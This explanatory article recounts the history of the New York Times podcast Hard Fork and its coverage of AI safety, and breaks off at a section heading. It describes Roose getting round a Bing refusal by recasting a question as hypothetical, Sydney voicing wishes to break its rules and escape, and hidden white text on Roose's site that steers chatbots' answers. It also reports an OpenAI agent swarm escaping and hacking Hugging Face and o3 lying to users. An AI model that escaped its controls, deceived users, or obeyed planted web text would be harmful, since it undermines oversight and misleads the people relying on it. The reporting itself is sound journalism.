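# Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast, and its coverage of AI safety

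## What was Hard Fork, and how did it come to cover AI safety?

Hard Fork was a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 to September 2026. It began as a general show about the tech industry and, over its first couple of years, came to focus mostly on artificial intelligence. A good share of that coverage concerned AI safety, meaning work on preventing AI systems from causing harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control.

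In AI safety, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary enough that it matters which one someone is using. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe.

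### The hosts and the pitch

Roose first worked at the Times in the early 2010s, covering Wall Street banks. He left for New York magazine and a media start-up, and returned in 2017 as a technology columnist. By the time Hard Fork launched, he had written three books: a memoir of a semester undercover at Liberty University, an evangelical college; *Young Money*, about junior bankers; and *Futureproof*, about how people can stay employed as automation spreads. Newton covered the Arizona legislature before he moved to technology. He spent seven years at The Verge, where he reported on the trauma content moderators suffered at work. In 2020 he left to found Platformer, which he continued to write alongside the podcast.

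The idea for the show came out of *Rabbit Hole*, an eight-part Times audio series about internet radicalization that Roose hosted in 2020. He became fixated on the medium. In *Leaving The Times*, his June 2026 farewell to the paper, Roose says he listened to every show in the iTunes top 100 to work out what made them succeed, and found that he mostly liked loose chat shows with several hosts who got along. So he pitched one with Newton, a friend who had never worked at the Times but was a strong reporter and had a background in improv comedy.

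*What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026) dates the pitch to 2021, during Silicon Valley's crypto boom, when the two men expected to cover an attempt to rebuild the internet on the blockchain rather than AI. They proposed a three-host roundtable on crypto, meme stocks and the metaverse called "Not Gonna Make It", a taunt that crypto enthusiasts used on Twitter against people who had not bought in. The Times turned it down.

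The project was rescued when Kara Swisher, a veteran tech journalist, left her own Times podcast. The paper had a feed with subscribers but no show, and it gave the slot to Roose and Newton. Their first-choice title was already taken, so they used their second, which was also crypto jargon. A "hard fork" is a change to a blockchain's rules that splits it into two incompatible versions. Swisher's audience received the new show without asking for it, and Roose recalls early reviews from listeners who wanted to know how to get rid of "these idiots".

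The New York Times' *What's a Hard Fork?* (2022), the page for the show's trailer, gave Friday, 7 October 2022 as the date of the first episode. AI had only a small part in the launch publicity. The announcement in Editor & Publisher, *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, included questions about whether the metaverse would ever exist, what was going on with AI-generated art, and whether the era of social media was over. Within weeks, Elon Musk had bought Twitter, a company on which Newton was breaking one story after another, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Roose, who had already written a book touching on AI and had sources in the industry, calls the timing lucky.

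### Two people talking

A typical episode ran a little over an hour. The hosts discussed the week's main story, interviewed a guest, and finished with something lighter, often a recurring game. In HatGPT they pulled headlines out of a hat and reacted to them, and in Hot Mess Express they rated the week's wildest tech news. Davis Land, the founding producer, came up with the rule that listeners should always hear somebody laughing before the theme song. The show started publishing on YouTube in October 2023. In January 2026 the Times hired Vjeran Pavic, a former colleague of Newton's at The Verge, to take the show into a "video-first era", in the words of an internal memo reprinted in *NY Times hires editor for tech news show "Hard Fork"* (Roush, 2026).

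Both hosts thought the show's looseness had some journalistic value. Newton told Longform, a podcast that interviews writers, that people "actually like to be a little bit confused" and enjoy hearing others talk through things they do not fully understand. He had found this counterintuitive and expected many editors to scoff at it. Roose said that a printed column feels definitive, whereas a podcaster can admit to not knowing what to make of a story and ask listeners to check back in a month.

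Conversation is a reasonable way to cover a technology whose capabilities change every few months and whose dangers are partly forecasts. A discussion of whether AI might escape human control can end in disagreement, while a newspaper column on the subject has to reach a conclusion. But it is harder to hold people to provisional remarks. A listener who wanted to know what the two hosts thought of a given risk in 2024, for example, would have to piece it together from asides, and might find that they disagreed.

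### From FTX to "A.I. Safety Goes Mainstream"

The short descriptions that the Times attached to each episode are the best running record of what the show covered. They were meant to attract listeners, so they are much better evidence of which topics the hosts chose than of what the hosts concluded.

In the autumn of 2022 the show's topics were crypto and Elon Musk. The 18 November episode, listed in *Explore every episode of Hard Fork*, covered the collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange Sam Bankman-Fried had founded, and Musk's demand for an "extremely hardcore" Twitter. Newton joked in 2026 that he was still haunted by the thought that, had the show begun slightly earlier, Bankman-Fried would have come on and charmed the hosts. That is a real risk for a show built on friendly conversations with founders.

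AI became a major subject of Hard Fork in February 2023. On three successive Fridays, the hosts covered the origins of ChatGPT, Microsoft's new AI-powered Bing search (with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as guests), and Roose's long and disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot. The chatbot used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and told Roose that it was in love with him. Such an exchange makes it easy to anthropomorphize a chatbot, or attribute to it human feelings or intentions that it may not have. Newton recalls that Roose's account drew a fair amount of ridicule along with worldwide attention.

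Newton also maintains that "from the beginning" he and Roose asked AI executives how they planned to build their systems safely. The episode descriptions support him from quite early on. The description of the Altman and Scott episode mentioned search and a corporate arms race, but not safety. By 31 March 2023, when Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai came on, the description advertised a discussion of how to balance innovation and safety, and of a company's dilemma over whether to hurry to catch up or move slowly with a potentially harmful technology.

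The turn to AI was gradual. Roose doesn't date the decision to focus almost exclusively on it, and Newton writes that after the Sydney conversation the show pursued AI harder than any other story but still made room for others. In June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT came out, two episodes in a row had no advertised AI segment. One covered Apple's headset, crypto lawsuits and teenagers on social media, and the other covered the YouTuber MrBeast, misinformation and a revolt by Reddit's moderators. AI policy became more prominent that autumn. On 3 November the show carried Newton's account of watching President Biden sign an executive order on AI at the White House. According to the episode description, the order had something in it for everyone worried about the technology. On 1 December the hosts discussed new reporting on the fight between OpenAI's board and Altman.

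The spring of 2024 brought a dense run of safety stories, several of them about OpenAI. *Hard Fork*'s numbered listings for those weeks show how quickly the subject moved between the comic and the serious:

| Date (2024) | What the episode covered |
|---|---|
| 10 May | Roose's month of cultivating 18 AI companions, one of which Newton interviewed |
| 17 May | OpenAI's GPT-4o model and its "uncannily emotive" voice |
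| 24 May | The dispute over an OpenAI voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's, after she had declined to provide one |
| 31 May | Errors in AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search answers; an Anthropic researcher on looking inside a language model; a "Safety Vibe Check" |
| 7 June | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on why he risked almost $2 million in equity to criticize the company |

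The 31 May episode is a good example of the mixture. Josh Batson of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, explained an experiment that had made the company's chatbot Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. The result was funny, but it also showed that researchers could find a concept inside a large language model and strengthen it, which bears directly on whether anyone can check what such a model is doing. The Times billed it as a major breakthrough. The same episode reviewed recent safety news, prompted by OpenAI's decision to withdraw Newton's early access to its new voice assistant on safety grounds. A week later, Kokotajlo gave one of his first public interviews about what he called a reckless culture at OpenAI. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, appeared in the same episode, and the hosts wore hockey jerseys to meet him.

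In October 2024 the show covered SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed. According to the episode description, the bill "would have curtailed the growth of the technology". That summary is loaded, because the two sides disagreed about whether the bill would have slowed that growth. Its main effect would have been to require developers of the largest models to plan and test for catastrophic harms. The hosts thought the veto had drawn attention away from 18 other AI bills that Newsom had signed, and they spent the segment discussing what was in them.

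In the early 2025 episode *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame*, Amodei discussed a new Claude model, the AI race with China and his hopes and fears for the next two years. Regular visits from people like Amodei gave the show much of its value, but they also exposed it to the charge of access journalism, or going easy on powerful people to keep getting interviews with them. That July, the episode "X Hits Grok Bottom" covered Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on his social network. The year's last new episodes before the holidays focused less on AI and included a postmortem on the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but on 26 December the show asked where all the promised AI-driven science was.

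By 2026 nearly every episode of *Hard Fork* covered AI. Of the fifteen episodes The New York Times listed from 27 February to 29 May, eleven opened with an AI story. Three opened with other subjects (jury verdicts against social media companies, Tim Cook's departure from Apple, and prediction markets) but had AI segments later. The remaining episode, about driverless cars, was borrowed from another Times podcast.

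The kind of AI story had changed too. In January the hosts were trying out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in February, as The New York Times' *Hard Fork* titles record, they had a segment called "An A.I. Agent Slandered Me". An agent in this sense is a system that carries out tasks by itself and does not merely answer questions. The biggest running story of the late winter was a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the show followed for four episodes running. Anthropic objected to the use of its technology for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, and within hours OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that it said ruled out the same two uses. Roose and Newton put out a special half-hour episode that Sunday, asking whether the terms really differed or whether the government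 was pursuing a vendetta. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as Newton discloses in his columns.)

On 10 April the hosts discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. They asked whether Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for using the model on defense first, would give software companies enough of a head start. The following week, after attacks on the homes of Altman and an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, they debated why AI and data centers had become so unpopular. In May, as the Trump administration considered checks on new models before release, they ran an episode titled "A.I. Safety Is So Back".

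The August episode descriptions on The New York Times' *Hard Fork* page dealt largely with AI safety. On 7 August the hosts discussed a White House framework for regulating AI models that the government would not let the public read. They also interviewed Chris Painter, president of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, about agents going rogue and how to bring models under control. A week later they examined an optimistic essay by Mark Zuckerberg under the title "Zuckerberg's Anti-Doom Fantasy", which suggests they were unconvinced. On 21 August they covered OpenAI's decision to stop training new models while it reviewed its security. The decision followed a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by what Newton described as a swarm of agents that had escaped from OpenAI. On 28 August Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology,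 returned to explain why banning data centers would not slow AI down. Booking Painter and Narayanan in the same month suggests that the hosts were still looking for guests who disagreed about how alarmed to be.

### How many people were listening?

The public evidence does not establish how many people listened to Hard Fork. Roose says only that the show was soon doing "respectable numbers". In late July 2025 it ranked third among technology podcasts on Apple's American chart and eighth on Spotify's. Such charts rank a show against its rivals at a given moment and do not reveal how many people listen.

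By June 2026 the feed held 200 episodes with a median length of 67 minutes, according to the directory Play Podcasts. Roose also uses the round figure of 200. The total slightly overstates the hosts' output, because the Times often filled their weeks off with an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* or another of its podcasts.

Hard Fork also sold out two live shows in San Francisco. The first was in 2025, and the second, whose guests included Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, was released as an episode in June 2026. TIME (2026) includes the podcast, with the tagline "Making sense of AI and beyond", in *The 100 Best Podcasts of All Time*, a list first published in July 2025. Roose's account of the audience is anecdotal. He mentions chief executives in Silicon Valley, botanists in Scotland, schoolteachers in Oregon, and 11-year-olds who listened with their parents. The only pattern he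 saw was that people were interested in AI or afraid of it.

### Leaving the Times

On 18 June 2026, Roose announced that he would leave the Times in August and start a media company with Newton (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). He had no complaint about the paper. He wrote that he and Newton wanted to "build something we would own". Newton's success with Platformer had persuaded him that a journalist could run a business. Newton later attributed the decision to San Francisco's founder culture, which he had found contagious.

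Roose had promised a last episode in August, and the hosts spent that month retiring their games one by one, but they carried on for a few more weeks. Their final episode, "A.I. Safety Goes Mainstream + a 'Hard Fork' Exit AMA", came out on 18 September 2026. Its first half covered why AI safety was suddenly getting so much attention, and why the leading AI companies were asking for regulation that the Trump administration was refusing to give them.

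*Hard Fork* continued, and the Times kept its name and feed, as it had kept Swisher's. On 1 October, the feed carried a two-minute trailer introducing Max Read, a technology writer who had been a guest in 2023, as guest host "for the next few months" with a changing panel of Times reporters. His first full episode, the next day, was about AI agents and how dangerous they might be. An episode on 30 October covered Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and one on 6 November covered what the midterm elections meant for the tech industry.

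Roose and Newton's new show is *Machine Gods*, made in partnership with NPR, the American public radio network. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*, report that the two own the parent company equally, that NPR handles distribution and advertising sales, and that Platformer remains a separate business. The plan was a video-first program twice a week from October 2026, with one episode for interviews and one for news, and a radio version in early 2027. However, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized an NPR promotional e-mail on 27 October that described the show as weekly. Newton told Flynn and Fischer that radio was part of the attraction because it reaches people involved in Washington policymaking at a critical time for AI regulation.

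The launch also coincided with Roose's fourth book, *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build artificial superintelligence, due out on 6 October. Roose complained in the announcement from NPR (2026) that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying". He and Newton call their alternative "AI realism", which means taking AI's progress and dangers seriously without assuming that the outcome will be catastrophe or utopia.

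## What happened when Kevin Roose talked to Bing's Sydney, and what did it change?

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave journalists and other testers a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model. Roose loved it at first. Next Big Idea Club quotes him announcing that he would make Bing the default search engine on his desktop computer. A week later he had changed his mind, and wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) that the chatbot was "not ready for human contact" and that talking to it had kept him awake.

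Roose had the conversation behind that column on the night of Tuesday 14 February, after a Valentine's Day dinner with his wife. It lasted about two hours, and the Times published the entire transcript, roughly 10,000 words. Hard Fork covered it in the episode *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm*.

### The conversation

Roose told the podcaster Derek Thompson, in an interview that The Ringer published, that he had seen screenshots of other people testing the limits of what Bing would write and wanted to try it himself. He began by asking who he was talking to and what its internal code name was. When the chatbot declined to give the code name, he asked "is it Sydney?", a name that leaks had already made public. He then asked about its rules, the abilities it lacked and what stressed it out. The answers were cheerful and full of emojis.

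In his fifteenth message, Roose introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind where people hide their darkest desires. The chatbot summarized web search results about Jung, wrote that it was "just a chat mode" with nothing to repress, and then added that maybe it did have a shadow self. Roose asked it to tap into that feeling and be as unfiltered as possible. It warned that this was only an experiment and not "the real me", then listed many wishes, including to be free, powerful and alive, to break its rules and to escape the chatbox.

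Roose then asked what destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self. The chatbot's answer appeared, then vanished, and a stock refusal replaced it. He reworded the question as a hypothetical that broke no rules, and got a list that included deleting Bing's data, hacking websites and manipulating users into doing dangerous things. When he asked for something more extreme, the chatbot wrote about manufacturing a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before that answer vanished too. The chatbot asked to change the subject, but Roose asked it, "as a friend", to keep going. It called him pushy and manipulative and told him to go away, and he apologized.

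The conversation then became lighter. The chatbot made up an engineer called Alice and two researchers called Bob and Carol, giving each a surname and a funny story. When Roose pointed out that he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, the chatbot replied that the names were aliases. Roose said it was unfair of them to hide their real names and asked how that felt, and the chatbot wrote a page about feeling hurt. By then it had begun ending its replies by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it, and he answered that he trusted and liked it.

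The chatbot then offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He suggested a secret, "something you've never told anyone". It told him that it was really Sydney and that it was in love with him. The declaration seems less sudden in the transcript than in Roose's column, which describes it as coming "out of nowhere", because he had asked for a secret and had himself supplied the name Sydney in his third message. But he had not asked for love, and he couldn't get the chatbot off the subject. When he said he was happily married, it insisted that he wasn't. When he brought up movies, it said it wanted to watch romantic ones with him. Its answer to a question about programming languages ended in a passage on the language of love. Only a request for help buying a rake got an ordinary answer, with tips on handles and tines. Roose thanked it and said he had the feeling it wanted to talk about something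 else, and it went back to saying it wanted his love.

### Why a language model writes such things

A language model generates text by estimating how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given all the text so far, then adding one and repeating. The character it presents depends on its training and on the conversation so far. Bing's conversations began with instructions from Microsoft that users could not see. Among other things, these instructions called for "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging" replies and forbade disclosing the name Sydney.

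In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) goes through the transcript for the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. He compares the chatbot to an improv comedian, who has to accept whatever a partner says and build on it. Once Roose had introduced a "shadow self", the likeliest continuation combined dark desires with being a chatbot, and machines that want to be free are common in science fiction. McGregor says the stock refusals also became part of the script and made the next few replies more cautious. As Roose kept writing, those refusals counted for less, and the hidden instructions made up a smaller share of the text. McGregor also suspects that the conversation grew so long that the system started to drop its earliest parts.

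Microsoft gave a similar explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about its first week of testing. The company acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into an unintended style. It thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone.

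McGregor's claim that every response can be explained by the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of how people write on the internet is too strong. Nobody reran the conversation with different prompts to see what changed, and an explanation this flexible would fit almost any transcript. It accounts well for the shadow-self monologue, but it is less clear why the model kept talking about love through half a dozen changes of subject. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why it had happened.

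### Other users had the same trouble

Roose's prompting explains the direction his conversation took, but Bing could also go wrong without such prompting. One user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and demanded an apology when corrected. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that Bing had told a Washington Post journalist it felt "betrayed and angry". The chatbot also compared the technology reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

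*'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes an earlier warning, a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, almost three months before Roose's conversation. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not authenticate the exchange. Microsoft did not comment on it, but confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney, based on earlier models, in India in late 2020.

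This makes Scott's comment to Roose look generous to Microsoft. He called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may well be true, but a member of the public had apparently already discovered something very similar. Microsoft also had reason to be alert, since Scott had told Hard Fork that same month that the company learned a great deal from Tay, a Twitter chatbot it withdrew in 2016 after the bot began posting racist and sexist messages.

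### What Microsoft changed

On 17 February, the day after Roose's column came out, Microsoft limited Bing users to 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. According to the company's data, the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Under the new limit, Roose's conversation would have ended when he asked to see the chatbot's rules, ten messages before he brought up Jung. Roose told Thompson that Microsoft had first tried a limit of 11 responses, but the company's announcement does not mention this. Bing also began to cut off questions about its feelings or Sydney.

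Testers complained that they wanted longer chats, and by 25 March Microsoft had raised its chat limits to 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

Microsoft attributed the caps to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model. Roose's was the most famous of them, and the timing suggests that it influenced the decision. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose called his column about Sydney probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. He believed that other companies had stripped the personality out of their chatbots in response, and he had heard that engineers at one of them listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as their top priority for a release. He regretted this a little, because he found the new chatbots dull.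 The evidence for his influence is mostly hearsay, however, and in the same column he also attributes the blandness to corporate customers' dislike of risk and AI companies' fear of regulators and lawsuits.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

The main objection to the Sydney column is that Roose steered a text generator into writing fiction and then reported the fiction as real feeling. Some of the column's language supports this objection. Roose described a "split personality", compared Sydney to a moody teenager trapped inside a search engine, and wrote that the chatbot "confessed" things to him. He also admitted, before describing the conversation, that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. Near the end he wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient, but readers may remember the love story and forget these caveats.

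Some critics think this is a habit. When Roose wrote in 2024 that new chatbots had "playful intelligence" and "basic emotional intuition", Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* called him credulous for ascribing these qualities to "a predictive text generator". McGregor worries that if people hold a chatbot responsible for what it writes, they may excuse the company that built it.

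The reply to the first half of the objection is that Roose's conversation revealed a problem by showing that people could steer Bing this way. Microsoft was planning to offer it to the general public, including people who were lonely, unstable or malicious. Provoking a system to find out how it fails is a normal way to test it. Roose also said he feared that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, which they could do without having feelings. These replies seem right to me as far as they go.

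 It does not rescue the second half, because Roose could have reported the same failure without the language of confession and desire.

The objection came up again in April 2025, when Roose wrote a column about Anthropic's research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. Kyle Fish, the researcher Anthropic had hired to study it, told him there was perhaps a 15% chance that Claude or another current system was conscious. A model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings will produce similar descriptions whether or not it has any, so transcripts like Sydney's can't establish whether a model is conscious.

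### What later chatbots wrote about Roose

For months after the column, readers sent Roose screenshots of chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. In the strangest case, described in his account excerpted by Longreads, a user asked a version of Llama 3, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, how it felt about Roose. It replied with a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose theorized that AI companies had trained their models on coverage of the Sydney affair, and that the models had learned to associate him with a chatbot's demise and "saw me as a threat."

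The web developer Baldur Bjarnason objected that the rant showed only what people on the internet tend to write about Kevin Roose. He and Roose largely agree that the rant came from text in the training data. They disagree about whether it makes sense to say that the model sees someone as a threat, and Bjarnason has the better argument on that point.

In his 30 August 2024 column, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, Roose tried to repair his reputation with chatbots. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that he added white text to his personal website, invisible to human visitors, telling AI models to portray him favorably. Within days, chatbots praised him and left out the negative coverage unless asked for it. He also planted a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT found the claim but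 labeled it humorous and untrue.

If the hidden text changed chatbots' answers within days, it almost certainly did so through search. Training sets a model's internal numbers, and new web pages do not change them until the company trains the model again. But many chatbots also search the web while answering and add what they find to the text that the model continues. If a model is hostile without searching, the hostility has to come from training or the user's prompt, and a paragraph on Roose's website would not fix it. Roose allowed that the improvement might have been a coincidence, and he had no comparison case. Still, the mention of moon orphanages shows that at least one chatbot was reading his hidden text.

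### Did it bring AI safety into the mainstream?

Newton wrote in September 2026 that the Sydney conversation "brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream". The Times put it on the front page, and Roose recalls wall-to-wall news coverage, mentions in congressional hearings and a craft beer called Sydney Loves Kevin. It is harder to establish whether the conversation changed what the public thought.

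The polls appear to fit Newton's claim. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. This was the only large jump in the series. The figure was 37% in 2021 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

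But the two surveys on either side of the jump were more than seven months apart. Pew Research Center ran the first on 12–18 December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the second from 31 July to 6 August. In between, tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. The two surveys can't separate the effect of Roose's column from that of these events. Pew's question was also about AI in daily life, which includes jobs and privacy as well as any concerns Sydney might have raised.

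Polls about human extinction come closer to what people in AI safety worry about, and they support Newton less. In late January, before Bing's chatbot launched, Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 American adults and found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. On 3 April, about seven weeks after the column, YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the top two answers. The polls' wording and methods differ too much to conclude that worry fell, but they don't show a surge after Sydney.

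The rise is clearer in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that in February 2022, 7% of Britons named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, and about 15 months later 17% did. YouGov linked the increase to ChatGPT and to a statement on extinction risk that leading AI figures had just signed, but did not mention Bing.

Studies of the press also point to ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that AI news increased so much after November 2022 that almost any AI-related topic would have received more space, though its method cannot establish causes. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in the Swedish press, articles about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, increased most from January 2023. Articles about long-term risks increased less, and most articles made no central argument about risk.

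It also depends on whether "mainstream" means that many people hold a belief or that it affects how many of them vote. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

The evidence supports, at most, that the column gave journalists and politicians a vivid example when ChatGPT had already made them curious, and that it helped push Microsoft to limit Bing. Even that credit belongs mainly to the newspaper, because people could read the column and transcript on the Times' website, and then its front page, without listening to the podcast. No poll or press study isolates what Hard Fork added.

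## What did the heads of AI companies say about danger, and how hard were they pressed?

In June 2026 Roose wrote that Hard Fork had interviewed every major AI leader. By his count the show had talked to Sam Altman of OpenAI twice, Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, three times. (He seems to have left out Altman's joint appearance with Microsoft's Kevin Scott in February 2023.)

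| Guest | Episode released | The occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 21 July 2023 | Roose had spent several weeks reporting inside Anthropic |
| Altman | 21 November 2023 | OpenAI's board had fired Altman after the recording |
| Hassabis | February 2024 | Google had paused its Gemini chatbot's pictures of people |
| Amodei | 28 February 2025 | Anthropic had a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Hassabis | 23 May 2025 | Google was holding its annual developer conference |
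| Altman and Brad Lightcap | 27 June 2025 | The first Hard Fork live show |
| Hassabis and Josh Woodward | 18 November 2025 | Google was launching Gemini 3 |

At least three of the seven interviews coincided with a launch or a product showcase, when companies like to offer their chief executives to journalists. In those interviews, the hosts had many new products to get through as well as any questions about danger.

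### A lawsuit and a boyfriend

Both hosts had a conflict of interest. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyrights in training large language models, and Roose worked for the Times. Newton was an independent contractor there, but his partner works at Anthropic. (Newton called him his boyfriend in 2025 and his fiancé by September 2026.)

The Times benefits if a court finds against OpenAI, and Newton has a personal reason to want Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to do well. The bias to look for is therefore harsh treatment of OpenAI and gentle treatment of Anthropic. Google also has a financial tie to Anthropic. Before the Hassabis interview in May 2025, Newton described Anthropic as "a Google investment" while disclosing where his boyfriend worked.

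The hosts made their disclosures often, usually as a joke, so regular listeners almost certainly heard them. At the live show in June 2025, they asked who was excited to hear the disclosures, and Newton told the audience that his boyfriend might be in the room. Listeners could learn from the disclosures that a bias might exist, but not how large it was. Newton also continued to cover Anthropic, including its dispute with the Pentagon.

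### Altman walks on early

The hosts recorded Altman's first full interview two days before OpenAI's board fired him on Friday 17 November 2023. They released it the following Tuesday as Hard Fork's *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023). At that point the latest news was that Microsoft had hired him, and according to the episode's description, nobody knew what would happen next. He was back in charge of OpenAI within days.

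Altman gave his second interview on 24 June 2025, alongside OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, before nearly 700 people in San Francisco. Backstage, Newton invited Altman to make fun of him. Altman replied that he didn't strike first, but he did strike back. When the hosts went out to introduce the segment, the two executives walked on minutes early and sat down. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton concluded that the executives were hoping to rattle the hosts.

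Altman soon asked whether they were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". The Times's lawyers wanted OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT users' logs during the lawsuit, including conversations that users had deleted. Newton later said the lawyers would want to see what ChatGPT had written because the case is partly about whether it reproduces copyrighted material. On stage, the hosts said they were journalists with no part in the lawsuit. Altman asked Roose for his opinion of it anyway, and Roose asked if Altman was trying to get him fired.

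One of the hosts then said that it must be hard when someone uses your data in a way you don't want. PC Gamer put the line in the headline of *OpenAI execs whine about the New York Times lawsuit*. Altman e-mailed an apology that night.

Roose's question about regulation was probably the hardest, because Altman had to explain a change in his own position. Two years earlier, Altman had told Congress that AI needed more regulation. He now wanted light regulation and supported a federal law that would override the states' AI rules. He said that a patchwork of state laws would be a mess, and that he had become something like "jaded" about whether policymakers could keep up with the technology. He still wanted some adaptable rules for "the really risky capabilities". He didn't say which capabilities he meant, and the hosts moved on without asking.

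One host told Altman that o3, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, was useful but lied more than earlier models, like a "crafty, shifty assistant". Altman agreed that the problem had got a little worse. He said OpenAI had been at an earlier stage of learning how to align reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and he expected the next version to be much better. This amounted to an admission that the company had released a new kind of model while it was still working out how to make such models do what people intended, but the next question was about OpenAI's hardware plans.

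The hosts pushed harder on mental health. They raised reports that ChatGPT had led people into conspiracy theories and mystical delusions, and asked Altman whether he could stop this and wanted to. He said of course he wanted to, and that the model tried to steer users in crisis toward professional help. When a host suggested a label telling users that they were not talking to God, Altman conceded that OpenAI had not worked out how to get a warning through to someone on the edge of a psychotic break. The conversation then turned to a man in Costa Rica who credited ChatGPT with saving his marriage, which Roose joked made up for a chatbot's attempt to break up his own.

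The hosts asked Altman and Lightcap about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Lightcap said there was no evidence for it. A host replied that listeners had written in to say they had just lost their jobs as junior coders. Altman then acknowledged that there would be "real pain" and that the change would probably come faster than earlier ones. But he thought society's inertia would slow it and that the new jobs would be better.

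Nobody asked about losing control of AI. Altman had recently written in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started", and he told the audience to expect years of extreme progress and models that could do meaningful AI research. The natural follow-up would have been to ask how OpenAI would keep control of a system that was helping to build its successor. Instead, the hosts asked Lightcap what this meant for OpenAI as a company, and he talked about one person running a business with billions of dollars in revenue.

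That omission looks worse after the summer of 2026, when what Newton called a "rogue agent swarm" from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. Altman's position had become stronger by then. According to PBS's *What did we learn from the Elon Musk Sam Altman trial?*, a jury took only a couple of hours to reject Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against him. Newton had already written in Platformer, after the live show, that Altman once answered to a board with varied views on how to build AI safely but now played only by his own rules.

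### Amodei, and why a worried company builds AI

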